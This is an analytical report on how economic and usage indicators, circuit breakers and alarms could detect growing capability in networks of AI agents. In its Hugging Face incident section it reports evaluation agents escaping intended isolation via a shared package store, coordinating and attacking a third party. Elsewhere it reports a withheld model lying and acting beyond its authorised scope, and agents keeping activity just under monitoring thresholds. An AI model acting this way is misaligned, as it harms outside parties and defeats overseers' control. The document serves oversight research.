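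For current systems, Imas and colleagues cite estimates by Ord that put the power between 0.48 and 0.68, so doubling the number of copies would raise output by about 40% to 60%. They caution that this probably understates the value of AI teams, because it doesn't count the time teams save. They also report that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, estimates that coordination between agents accounts for less than 10% of recent breakthroughs at the frontier of AI. This is one insider's judgment, but it fits the other evidence that most of the work still comes from single agents.

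Sixteen copies also use 16 times as much computing as one, so this test needs a comparison with a single agent that gets the same total. The researchers do recommend holding total computing fixed when comparing generations of models. A bigger limitation is that identical copies have the same strengths and weaknesses, so the test would detect a well-organised group of copies but could miss a group of different specialists. Testers could check for this by replacing some copies with specialised agents, keeping total computing the same, and seeing whether the group completes jobs that the copies could not.

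Indicators may still have a role, because Imas and colleagues find that a coordination improvement too small to appear on any benchmark could reorganise an economy near a tipping point. In their model, once the value for AI coordination exceeds 1, nearly all production in a very large market moves to giant AI firms. This result is a mathematical property of the model rather than a forecast, and Imas and colleagues expect regulation, competition and limited capacity to prevent anything so extreme.

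### What company accounts could add

Imas and colleagues also propose tracking what firms spend on AI compared with payroll, which would reveal agents that employment figures leave out. For example, a company with 30 employees and 500 busy agents looks small if one counts only the people.

However, spending alone would not identify a capable network. Suppose a firm pays its staff $8 million a year and spends $2 million on AI, or 20% of the total. If AI prices halve and the firm uses the same amount, the share falls to about 11%, even though the agents do the same work. The $2 million could also pay for either one expensive model or a thousand cheap agents that work together. Accounts would have to record the number of agents, the computing power they use and their output, as well as the amount spent.

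Early evidence on firms is ambiguous in the same way. Studies that Imas and colleagues cite find that AI-native start-ups employ 25% fewer people than comparable young firms, with flatter hierarchies and smaller shares of managers and entry-level workers. The researchers consider this consistent with AI that is competent but coordinates poorly, since a person with good AI tools can do more alone. But a start-up whose agents coordinated well might also need fewer managers. The difference may also reflect the founders' choice of business, if AI-native firms tend to sell products that need few staff.

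Firms run mainly by AI would be more direct evidence. Imas and colleagues point to experiments from 2025 in which AI agents ran shops. The agents' performance deteriorated over long periods unless developers added substantial scaffolding. Those systems are old by now, but their dependence on scaffolding suggests that organisation, as well as the model, determined whether the shop survived.

Their model also gives a reason to watch new firms separately from existing ones. Where people and AI work in the same firms, AI replaces people gradually as it improves, and the ratio of AI spending to payroll should rise. Where they work in separate firms, the change can be sudden. In one simulation, all twelve human specialists keep their jobs until AI coordination reaches about 0.85. AI-only firms then become cheaper than human-only firms, and specialist employment drops to zero. The human-only firms'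 accounts would have shown no AI spending before the drop.

### When people are part of the network

Networks can also buy missing skills from people, for example by hiring someone to photograph a flat or collect a parcel. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that human participation arguably makes patchwork AGI trivial, since general ability may be easy to achieve with a person's help. Their weaker definition still includes networks that hire people, as long as the agents set the goals.

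Removing the people from a network and seeing what the agents can still do would show how much the network depends on those people, but not who is in charge. For example, a network may need a courier for every delivery even though he makes none of the decisions.

Current indicators rarely record who sets the goals. Suppose the owner of an online shop decides to start selling in Germany and tells her agents to translate the listings and hire a photographer. In another shop, an agent decides to start selling in Germany, arranges the translations and hires the same photographer. The payments, the freelance contract and most of the usage records could be identical in both cases.

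To tell the shops apart, an indicator would need to record who proposed the goal, who could change or stop it, who divided up the work and who accepted the result. Tomašev and colleagues propose tamper-proof logs that would let overseers trace an outcome through a chain of agents to the original decision. They also propose linking each agent to its owner's verified legal identity. This establishes who is accountable, but the owner may have told the agents only to "grow the business". The log would therefore have to include the instruction given at every handover to show where a broad wish became a specific plan.

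Human approval can also be a formality. Someone who approves 300 plans in an hour spends an average of 12 seconds on each, yet would be recorded in a simple log as the decision-maker. Tomašev and colleagues warn that the volume of interactions could make human verification practically impossible, and that a highly capable system might manipulate the people who do it. Recording how long people spend on each plan and how often they change it would help, but a low rate of changes is hard to interpret. The agents may have taken control, or they may have learned what their owner wants.

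### Does the cause matter?

Arguably, the source of a new capability doesn't matter for a warning. If agents suddenly become able to break into well-defended computer systems, the danger is the same whether the cause is a better model, a better team of agents or more computing power. Waiting to work out fully how much each contributed could use up the time the warning was meant to provide. Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers that act before the cause is known. They slow or halt activity when an indicator crosses a threshold, and overseers classify the anomaly before activity fully resumes.

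This is a good argument for raising an alarm before anyone knows the cause, but the right response depends on the cause. A developer can restrict access to a dangerous new model, but that might achieve little if the ability came from a new orchestrator that works with older models, many of which are freely downloadable. If people were merely using the same agents more, restricting access might cause a lot of disruption without reducing any new capability.

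A case from July 2026 illustrates the difference. About 1,200 agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation were supposed to work in isolation. According to Imas and colleagues, they found a shared store of software packages and turned it into a message board with 70,000 messages, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Closing the shared store would have removed that channel without changing any agent's hacking skills. Restricting the model would have reduced those skills, but the next model could still have used the same flaw.

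Choosing a response requires only an estimate of what each intervention would achieve, not an exact division of credit between the model and the network. In the invented two-by-two example, replacing the new model with the old one would reduce the team's completion rate from 52% to 24%, while splitting up the team would reduce it to 35%. Either change would help, because much of the increase depends on having the new model and the team together. Whoever runs or hosts a network could estimate the effect of splitting it up by repeating a sample of its jobs in a secure test environment, with messages between the agents blocked and total computing unchanged. If the completion rate hardly fell, the network probably wasn't the main cause.

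## Which indicators move first, and what do they all miss?

Splitting up a network or withdrawing a model helps only if somebody notices the new capability in time. An indicator's delay depends on when it moves and when someone publishes the figure, which can be far apart. Business Today quotes Anthropic as saying that in March 2026 its AI agents first logged more working hours than its staff, but the company didn't publish this until October.

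### How long the figures take to appear

Publication lag is the time from the last day of data collection to the day the figure comes out. The March edition of Anthropic's Economic Index used data from 5 to 12 February and came out on 24 March, a lag of 40 days. The January edition, which used data from November, had a lag of about two months. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) includes usage up to early June, so its lag was about three weeks if it came out with the index's update of 26 June.

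The gaps between editions make the real wait longer. A capability that appeared on 13 February, the day after sampling ended, could not have affected a published edition until 26 June, 133 days later. Anthropic now samples conversations every day, but this won't shorten the wait unless it also publishes more often. In mid-November, the newest public data were more than five months old.

Settlements appear on the blockchain within seconds, so anyone can count them the same day. Working out what they mean takes much longer. Ling and colleagues' analysis of the November 2025 payments, for example, came out in July 2026.

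For the Remote Labor Index, the delay runs from a model's release to its score. Fable 5 came out in the second week of June and had a score in July, three to seven weeks later. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September and was on the leaderboard of 10 November, 68 days later. Human evaluation presumably takes much of this time. The automated judge would be faster, but it overrates newer models.

Official statistics are published on a schedule. The US Census Bureau runs its business survey in two-week rounds and normally publishes the results of each round within about two weeks. The first estimate of US output comes about a month after the quarter ends, and the first productivity figures follow about a week later. Statisticians then revise both.

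| Indicator | Time from end of data to publication | Main source of noise | Main gap in coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| x402 settlements | same day | wash trading | card payments, invoices and work inside one company |
| Real interest rates | same day | inflation and central bank policy | anything investors don't know |
| Census survey of businesses | about two weeks | wording of the question | how much each business uses AI |
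| Anthropic Economic Index | three weeks to two months | new users, products and classifiers | other companies' models |
| Task coverage | same as the index | sample size | work people do with other models |
| Remote Labor Index | three to ten weeks after a model's release | new scaffolds and budgets | unreleased models and work with client contact |
| AI companies' revenue | irregular | prices and computing supply | free use and the companies' own use |
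| US output and productivity | four to six weeks, then revisions | business cycle and productivity J-curve | work that nobody sells |

The two fastest indicators are also among the noisiest, because their figures appear before anyone has checked or adjusted them. The delay in the slower indicators is partly deliberate. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), which presents the lab's Transformation Tracker, explains that the tracker favours direct measures of economic impact over more speculative leading ones. The tracker should therefore give fewer false signals of transformation, but it will also confirm a real transformation late.

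### Which indicators moved after three major releases?

The releases of three strong models provide a rough check of how the indicators behave. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

Around the release of Opus 4.5, x402 settlements moved first. They reached their highest level in November and December, then fell sharply from 1 January. Neither movement is evidence about Opus 4.5, because self-payments made up over 40% of November's total and the fall began on the day Coinbase introduced its fee. Someone who took the count as a measure of capability would have wrongly concluded that agents improved greatly and then got much worse within about five weeks.

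The next indicator to move was an internal one at Anthropic, where code commits per engineer rose about 5.1-fold between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. By January, Anthropic staff were discussing whether the company needed fewer junior technical employees. These may have been the most informative early changes after the release, but the public didn't learn of them until October.

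The usage records barely moved in the expected direction. Between November and February, the automation share in chat fell by one percentage point. The share of jobs in which people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks stayed at about 49%, because nearly all the tasks in the February sample had appeared in earlier samples.

Anthropic reports that two narrower categories did grow, each at least doubling its share of API traffic. One is sales outreach, such as researching potential customers and drafting emails to them. The other is trading operations, such as monitoring markets and proposing investments. If agents had become more dependable, we would expect routine work that runs through software to grow. But if these categories were small to begin with, a few large customers could have doubled them.

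Scores on the Remote Labor Index hardly rose with Opus 4.5. The Center for AI Safety gives a combined completion rate of 3.3% for Opus 4.5 and three other systems, and also lists separate rates for the other three. These figures imply that Opus 4.5 completed about nine of the 240 projects. The best system when the index launched had completed six, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

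The Remote Labor Index was the first indicator to show a clear change after Fable 5. Its best published completion rate nearly quadrupled in July, although the scaffold had changed too. The usage index had no reading because its latest data ended just before the release. Settlements jumped in June, but Ling and colleagues traced the jump to one payer and one recipient. Stanford's update of 1 July found no break in productivity growth, but it came out only about three weeks after the release, far too soon for an effect on national output.

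By the end of September, neither the usage index nor the Remote Labor Index had published anything about GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's run rate, as reported in the press, rose steeply between mid-August and late September, but the later figure is unconfirmed and some of the growth presumably came before the release. Astra's completion rate was published in November. It had completed 20.8% of projects, 12 more projects than Fable 5. If the two results were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.5 percentage points, so the five-point gap would be weak evidence that Astra was better.

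The timing of the official surveys is harder to judge. Two of the three releases fell between the Census survey's November 2025 and July 2026 readings, so those readings can't show whether adoption jumped after either release.

Three releases can show the order of events but not whether one caused another. An indicator that jumps in one month out of three for unrelated reasons has about a 70% chance of jumping near at least one of three releases. Developers release models so often that almost any movement will follow a release. For example, Opus 4.6 came out during the week of the February usage sample.

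The check also provides little evidence about agent networks, because all three markers are releases of single models and networks rarely have a release date. The best available test of whether the indicators can detect a collective capability is an incident that happened between the second and third releases.

### The Hugging Face incident

About 700 of the 1,200 agents that exchanged messages during OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation joined the attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an outside account of how they cooperated. Two of the investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

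The investigators concluded that the group reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. One reason is that some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances on the test so that the others could learn from the results. One agent also became a coordinator without anybody giving it that role. While it was active, it sent roughly 10% of all assignments between agents. Nine of the 30 agents that the investigators sampled at random had received work that originated with it.

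This is unusually direct evidence that a group of agents can do more than its members can alone. But the agents ran mainly on two models, so the case is closer to a well-organised group of copies than to a mix of specialists. The agents also sometimes got into conflicts. The comparison with a single agent is the investigators' judgment, since nobody repeated the test with one agent given the same total computing.

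People learned of all this slowly, and not from economic data. In its technical report, OpenAI dates the first messages between agents to mid-May, during earlier training runs. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that on-duty staff traced the alert to the agents' message board but decided the evaluation could continue. The attack on Hugging Face's main systems ran from 11 to 13 July.

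Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that autonomous AI agents had attacked it. OpenAI didn't yet know the agents were its own. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask about the attack's effects. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were responsible and announced this the next day. The detailed reports followed on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended.

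None of the economic indicators could have detected the attack. The agents weren't working for clients or charging each other, and they ran on OpenAI's internal systems, which no public usage index samples. Even if OpenAI had published its total token use every hour, these agents would still have been hard to notice, because the company had launched tens of thousands of agents in the same set of experiments.

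A count of messages between agents could have risen very quickly. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, so the normal count was zero. Within a few hours of the first message on the main board in July, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. OpenAI had the records needed to count them, but the people in charge of incident response didn't at first understand how significant the messages were. Updating an economic index more often would not have detected the messages or helped those people understand them.

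The evidence has some limits. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI requested the outside investigation and confined it to events between 7 and 13 July. The investigators spent six days at the company. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although the investigators state that it removed nothing important without an explanation in the text. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test, and it believes the monitoring on its commercial products would have caught the activity. The case therefore shows what agents can do under those conditions, but it doesn't show how customers' agents normally behave.

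### Use inside AI companies

The model that did most of the work in the attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release. It had no customers, so it could not have affected sales, paid projects or the public usage figures. AI companies normally use and test their strongest models before anyone else can buy them, so new capabilities are likely to appear first where the indicators have the least coverage.

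Outsiders learn about this internal use mostly from voluntary reports. Wilmers and colleagues found six agent hours for every employee hour across the whole of Anthropic in August 2026. In the company's research organisations, the ratio was 19 to one, according to Financial Express. A company-wide average can therefore hide much heavier use in the departments that matter most for AI progress.

The delays are largely a choice. The August ratio came out on 16 October, about six and a half weeks after the month ended, but Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index for August after only about two and a half weeks. According to Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work*, over 90% of the company's AI R&D then involved AI that either worked with people or led the task under supervision.

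A company that can produce one internal figure within three weeks could probably publish the others just as quickly, but it could also stop publishing them if they became embarrassing or useful to competitors. Anthropic released the employment report while preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had an interest in looking productive. That isn't a reason to dismiss the figures, but outsiders would learn more from a fixed set of measures that the company had to publish every month.

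### Private models and missing countries

Anyone with suitable computers can download an open-weight model and run it without a provider keeping records. Download counts show very little about how a model is used, because a single download may serve one hobbyist or ten thousand agents, and people can copy the files without downloading them again. Chip sales and electricity figures include the computers running these models, but they don't show whether those computers are making videos, training a model or running a network of agents.

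Such a network would appear in economic data only if it dealt with outsiders. If it sold translations, the national accounts might eventually include the revenue, but they probably wouldn't show that agents did the work. A network that served only its owner might leave no record except an electricity bill.

Usage indexes also reveal little about countries where people mainly use other companies' models. The 20 countries that use Claude most per person account for 48% of population-adjusted use, up from 45% in the previous edition, according to Anthropic. People elsewhere may be falling behind in AI use, or they may be choosing other products. Suppose people in a country send 100 million requests to Claude and 100 million to a domestic model. If requests to the domestic model grow to 900 million, total AI use rises fivefold, but Claude's records don't change.

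National statistics would partly fill this gap, because they include output from firms that publish nothing themselves. However, they combine every cause of growth, so an analyst might learn that an industry had become more productive without learning whether AI agents contributed. Many countries also publish their statistics later and in less detail than the United States.

### Abilities with no lawful market

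Most of the indicators depend on people paying for work or being willing to report it, and few will do either when a network of AI systems plans a cyberattack or helps develop a weapon. Anthropic has left flagged conversations out of its index, so the public figures can omit such uses even when the company has seen them.

Misuse reports cover some of this activity. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Misuse Dossier And 2030 Economic Model, Published Days Apart* (2026) describes one that Anthropic published on 10 September. The report covers cases that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven categories that include cyber operations, surveillance, weapons development and fraud. The cases were therefore published between about ten days and nine months after Anthropic disrupted them.

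These reports are better evidence of dangerous abilities than any economic statistic, because they describe what people used the AI to do. But they include only cases that a company detected on its own service. The number of reported cases can therefore rise because detection improved or fall because the people or agents involved got better at hiding. Cases involving the most skilled networks are the most likely to be missing.

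### When companies or governments restrict a model

Restrictions can cut use to zero without changing what a model can do. On 12 June, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

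For almost three weeks, the capability would have appeared to be gone if measured by Fable 5 conversations. Total use of Claude might have barely changed, because Anthropic's other models stayed available, according to its statement in Willison (2026), *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. People could have switched to a weaker model and had as many conversations as before, even if the work became worse or needed more human help.

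The suspension could also test the usage indicators. Anthropic samples conversations daily, so it could check whether autonomy and success rates fell when Fable 5 became unavailable and recovered when it returned. This would be better evidence than comparing two editions months apart, since users and products would have had little time to change. But the suspension began on a Friday evening, just before the usual weekend rise in personal conversations, so Anthropic would have to compare the same days of the week. It would also have only a few days of data from before the suspension.

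At launch, Anthropic opened Fable 5 to all users but limited Mythos 5 to partners in its Glasswing programme, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Use of Mythos 5 therefore depended heavily on how many partners Anthropic admitted.

A developer may also withhold a model entirely. In late September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that observers had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at handling tasks without human help. The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws as FTC opens probe* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done.

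If the expectations were right, usage records don't show an increase in autonomy that they normally would, because the model never reached the public. Its developer withheld it because it had trouble staying in scope, which is more dangerous in a model that works well without help. As developers withhold more of their riskiest models, usage data will increasingly cover only the models they consider safe enough to sell. Flat usage would then be poor evidence that capability had stopped growing.

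News of a restriction can be an early signal. The public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned release date, whereas a usage index would have needed weeks or months of data after the release. But this signal depends on companies announcing their decisions or journalists finding out, and a developer can avoid explaining why it withheld a model by never mentioning it.

### Are wide economic effects what matters most?

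These gaps matter less to a government that wants to prepare for large changes in jobs and incomes. Such changes have to involve many firms and workers, so they should eventually appear in official statistics even if nobody knows which agents caused them. A working paper from the Anthropic Institute, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, gives an idea of how visible they might be. Its economists stress that their three scenarios are not forecasts. NDTV Profit reports these results for the US economy in 2030:

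| Scenario | Output compared with a world without AI | Equivalent extra growth per year over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | 0.4 percentage points |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher | 2.0 percentage points |
| Extreme | 32.4% higher | 7.3 percentage points |

The last column assumes that the effect builds up evenly. In the extreme scenario, annualised growth reaches 15.4% in 2030 and unemployment reaches 11.9%, so the effect would be obvious without a special index. Two extra points of growth a year would probably stand out within a year or two. The modest effect would be hard to separate from data revisions and the business cycle, and unemployment would rise only from 3.8% to 3.9%. The indicators would therefore work best in the scenarios where governments would need to do the most. In the extreme scenario, the economists consider transfers of about 9% of output, for which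 they see no precedent.

This is a good reason to keep the indicators, but it doesn't make them adequate for safety. A change in the labour market builds up over months or years, which leaves some time to respond even when the statistics come late. A network can do serious harm much faster. The Hugging Face attack ended five days after the agents set up their July message board, and even the two-week business survey might not have finished a round in that time.

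Economic data could still give some indirect warning if useful and dangerous skills develop together. For example, agents that complete a lot of paid security work can probably also find weaknesses to exploit, so rapid growth in that market would be a reason to test whether agents can carry out attacks. This link is plausible for cybersecurity, where defenders pay for much the same skills that attackers need, but less so for abilities that nobody can lawfully sell. The warning also depends on customers getting the agents before the danger arises, but the prototype behind most of the July attack never had customers.

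## Could the indicators be combined into a warning system?

No indicator is reliable enough to justify drastic action by itself, but several together might be. Tomašev and colleagues propose a supervised agent market that would include a warning system combining several indicators.

### Circuit breakers for a market of agents

Stock exchanges use circuit breakers to suspend trading when prices move too violently. Tomašev and colleagues propose similar ones for agents. Software would monitor the market in real time for a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an abnormal share of resources, or a jump in how fast the network makes new tools. New tools matter because they let agents do things nobody had planned for. Other triggers include a single agent creating many new agents and a sudden rise in success rates on benchmark tasks.

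The response depends on how serious the problem looks. The mildest steps raise the cost of each transaction or limit how many requests the fastest agents can send. The system can also quarantine a group of agents and cap its resources. In an emergency, it can disable whole classes of tools, such as those that let agents modify themselves, or pause all non-essential activity. The system would also have to track work that agents have passed to others, because stopping one agent doesn't stop the helpers it has already started.

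*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting action in the market. The delay would give people time to respond, but it would also slow every harmless purchase.

Pausing AI agents may not fix the flaw that caused a failure. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) examines networks in which many agents run on the same model and so share its flaws. Dividing the network into segments can stop a failure from spreading, but the agents still have the flaw when they restart. The monograph also treats circuit breakers as a control problem with incomplete information, since the operator sees only part of what the agents are doing.

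### What outsiders can measure today

Outside a closed market, each of these triggers has at best a partial substitute:

| Trigger | What outsiders can count | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| More transactions | x402 settlements | card payments, invoices and unpaid messages |
| One group taking over resources | each wallet's share of payments | each customer's use of computing power |
| Faster creation of tools | tools in public repositories | private tools |
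| Faster creation of agents | entries in public registries | agents that never register |
| Jump in success rates | published test results | results on jobs inside companies |

Settlements are the easiest to count, but operators manufacture so many of them that a sudden rise means little. Tool creation is more promising. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) tracked public servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol. The number of tools rose from about 4,888 in January 2025 to 177,436 in February 2026. The share of new servers that showed signs of AI help in their first month rose from 6% to 62%, although a person may still have decided what to build. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 to 1,578.

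These counts can give early notice of what agents are about to do. For example, an unofficial Google Calendar tool appeared in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added one to Claude. But a published tool may go unused. Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download figures, and a download doesn't show whether an agent ever called the tool.

Stein also warns that the method will stop being useful if agents build their own tools as they need them. Tomašev and colleagues want their trigger to detect something close to this, so the public count might grow more slowly just as the danger increased.

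Detecting a problem also doesn't give anyone the power to stop it. An AI company can slow its own customers' agents, and a payment company can raise its fees, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that no single organisation can control a system whose agents belong to several. The organisations would have to agree in advance who can order a pause and how the others must respond.

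### How often would an alarm be right?

Suppose a real change in collective capability occurs in 5% of months, and an indicator detects 70% of these changes but also gives a false alarm in 10% of the other months. Over 1,000 months, it would detect 35 of the 50 real changes and give 95 false alarms, so only 35 of its 130 alarms, or about 27%, would be real.

The same calculation is easier to extend in terms of odds:

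odds after an alarm = odds before × (share of real changes caught ÷ false-alarm rate)

The odds start at 1 to 19, and the alarm multiplies them by 7, which gives 7 to 19, or a chance of about 27%. If a second indicator with the same error rates also fires, and its errors are independent of the first's, the odds rise to 49 to 19, or about 72%. If the two always fire together, the second alarm adds no information and the chance stays at about 27%.

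Real indicators would usually fall somewhere in between. Suppose both detect real changes independently, but when the first gives a false alarm, the second has a 50% chance of giving one too, instead of 10%. If both fire, the chance of a real change is then only 34%.

Waiting for two alarms also means missing more real changes:

| Rule for raising the alarm | Real changes caught | False-alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is real |
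|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator fires | 70% | 10% | 27% |
| Both of two independent indicators fire | 49% | 1% | 72% |
| Either of two independent indicators fires | 91% | 19% | 20% |
| Both of two indicators that always agree fire | 70% | 10% | 27% |

The right rule for combining the indicators depends on the response it triggers. Suppose slowing the agents costs $1 million if the alarm is false and saves $5 million if it is real, while a full halt costs $21 million or saves $15 million. Slowing them is worthwhile once the chance of a real change exceeds about 17%, and a halt is better above about 67%. At 34%, for example, a slowdown is justified but a halt is not. One alarm would then justify a slowdown and two independent alarms would justify a halt, which is a good argument for graded responses.

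More frequent readings can make false alarms worse. If the 5% monthly chance is spread evenly over 30 days, the chance on any one day is about 0.17%. An alarm from a daily indicator with the same error rates would raise that chance to only about 1%, and there would be about three false alarms a month. A daily indicator therefore has to be much less noisy than a monthly one for its alarms to be equally convincing.

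Nobody knows the error rates of the economic indicators, because there are too few confirmed changes in collective capability to test them on. Even if an indicator had caught seven out of ten known changes, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 90%. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) leaves a related problem, how to spot risky user behaviour with few false positives, to future research.

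### Indicators that fail together

Tomašev and colleagues expect layers of defence to be robust only if their failures are largely uncorrelated. Many of the available indicators would not meet this condition.

The automation share, autonomy score, task coverage, effective coverage and R&D Automation Index all come from Anthropic's records, and Claude models did the classifying or rating, so they are not five independent pieces of evidence. If a new Claude model judged work more generously, several of them could rise in the same month even if nothing else had changed.

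Using a different company's data doesn't always solve this. Stein's tools come from public repositories, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted them into O*NET tasks using Anthropic's method. Anthropic used the same model to classify its November 2025 conversations. If Sonnet 4.5 tends to mistake office work for software work, both estimates of software's share will be too high. Human reviewers agreed with the model's broadest task categories 78% of the time. The total number of tools is less affected by this error because it doesn't depend on which task each tool matches.

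A single product can also move several indicators. Claude Code accounts for 69% of the AI-assisted servers in Stein's data, 77% of the coding agents' contributions in Amplifying's count, and a large part of Anthropic's API records. A price cut could raise all three indicators in the same week without any new capability. The Remote Labor Index also runs Anthropic's models in Claude Code, but extra customers wouldn't raise the completion rate, because people judge the models' work on a fixed set of projects.

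Optimism about AI can raise financial indicators such as investment, borrowing and spending on AI products at the same time, even if the optimism is mistaken. Similarly, a software boom can raise more than one grade on Stanford's tracker.

Indicators should rise together when capability improves, but a warning system that combines them could give false alarms if they also rise together at other times. Analysts could test for this by counting how often two indicators jumped at the same time in months with no major release. Few months would qualify, so for now analysts have to rely mostly on knowing how each indicator is built.

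### Fixed thresholds or trends?

A fixed threshold is easy to understand but quickly goes out of date when a quantity grows fast. The number of public agent tools doubled about every two and a half months over the period Stein studied. If growth was steady, an alarm set at 10,000 tools would have triggered in spring 2025 and stayed on since.

An alarm based on the trend would go off if the count began to double much faster than before. This works better for sudden changes, such as the arrival of a new orchestrator, but it can miss a gradual acceleration because each month looks normal compared with the previous one. A warning system therefore needs both a trend alarm and a threshold set at a count that would be dangerous however slowly it was reached.

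One way to combine them is to set the alarm far enough below the dangerous level to allow for growth before the next measurement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company that plans to do this with an "alert threshold" for its tests. If a capability doubles every four months and the company tests every four months, the alarm should go off at half the dangerous level. But if growth speeds up to a doubling every two months, a model just below the alarm at one test could be at almost twice the dangerous level by the next. The reviewers gave this company 50% for its system of tracking risks and recommended that it also monitor indicators other than capability.

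### Why RAND warns against trip wires

In their 2026 RAND review of how people forecast artificial general intelligence, Sarma and colleagues advise caution about using indicators as trip wires that automatically set off a response. They argue that thresholds are difficult to specify in advance, that people dispute what it means when AI crosses them, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. AI systems have already passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks that were meant to stay difficult for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically.

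*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI. On red lines, it similarly concludes that it is hard to say what level of risk a benchmark score represents, because benchmarks often miss important capabilities.

Sarma and colleagues nevertheless recommend explicit triggers for reassessing plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects by itself or substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. This recommendation is compatible with the warning about trip wires if crossing a threshold starts a review instead of a fixed response.

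Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold in the second example depends on what "substantially automated" means. By the company's August 2026 figures, it was below the threshold if only the 26% of research that Claude led counts, but far above it if work that people and AI did together also counts.

The history of ignored milestones can also be an argument for firmer commitments. Policy may have changed so little partly because no government had promised to act when AI reached a particular level. A government could commit to a small first step, such as convening its experts within two days of an alarm and publishing their decision. This would make it harder to do nothing, without requiring the government to know the right response in advance.

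Different policies also need different triggers. Sarma and colleagues would base help for workers, but not security measures, on observed changes in jobs, wages and productivity. Governments still need to start preparing that help before the trigger is met, because retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years to set up.

### What happens when people know the triggers

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops working well once people use it as a target. A warning system gives companies, traders and agents reasons to influence the indicators it tracks.

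Companies already try to do well on the measures that others watch. Sarma and colleagues report that the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta submitted to a popular leaderboard was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released. If regulators inspected every company whose AI led more than half of its research, a company could avoid inspection by having employees approve each step and calling the work collaborative. A company trying to impress investors might instead remove those approvals and call the work AI-led.

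Traders who inflate payment counts would have another reason to do so if high counts could halt a market. Someone who had bet that a token's price would fall could cheaply create fake traffic to trigger the circuit breaker.

Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to keep their activity just below any fixed threshold, for example by spreading out a burst of transactions. This could happen without the agents planning to deceive anyone, because if agents that trigger the alarm lose business, developers will tend to keep the versions that don't trigger it.

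One proposal is to change the metrics over time and hide the exact triggers from market participants, as auditors do. It also includes withholding details of the monitoring system from all the agents. These measures make the system harder to game, but they also make it harder for outsiders to check whether it is accurate or fair.

Bank regulators face the same problem. The US Federal Reserve runs annual stress tests to check whether large banks could survive a severe recession, and the results affect how much capital those banks must hold. In October 2025, it asked for comments on a plan to make the tests more transparent (Federal Reserve, 2025). Under the plan, it would disclose the equations, variables and coefficients in advance, according to Banking Dive.

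In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) explains why he opposed the plan to publish the models as a Federal Reserve governor. He expected banks to move into assets whose risks the models underestimate and to make their balance sheets look safer for the test. Banks might also neglect their own risk models and rely on the Federal Reserve's, and then they would all miss the same risks. If publication proved to be a mistake, the regulator couldn't make the models secret again.

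The case for disclosure is also strong. Volkova's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models* reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, complained of limited transparency and the lack of a meaningful appeals process. Bank trade groups had sued over the models in December 2024. A firm whose agents were suddenly stopped would have similar complaints, since it couldn't tell whether it had broken a reasonable rule or the operator was favouring a competitor. Tomašev and colleagues worry that powerful interests, or a patchwork AGI itself, could capture the market's infrastructure. Secret triggers would make such a takeover harder to notice.

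Random thresholds could reduce this conflict, because the rule can be public even if the current threshold is secret. Suppose the operator announces that each day's threshold will be a random number between 500 and 1,000 transactions a minute. An agent that always makes 999 would exceed it almost every day, and one that always makes 750 would exceed it on about half of days, with about a 3% chance of going five days unnoticed. The operator could publish each threshold a week later so that outsiders could check whether it had followed the rule. An agent could still split its transactions among many accounts, so this works only if the operator can tell which accounts the same agent controls.

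### Who holds the data?

Most of the data that a warning system needs belong to private companies:

| Data | Who holds them | What outsiders get |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations and API requests | AI companies | voluntary summaries |
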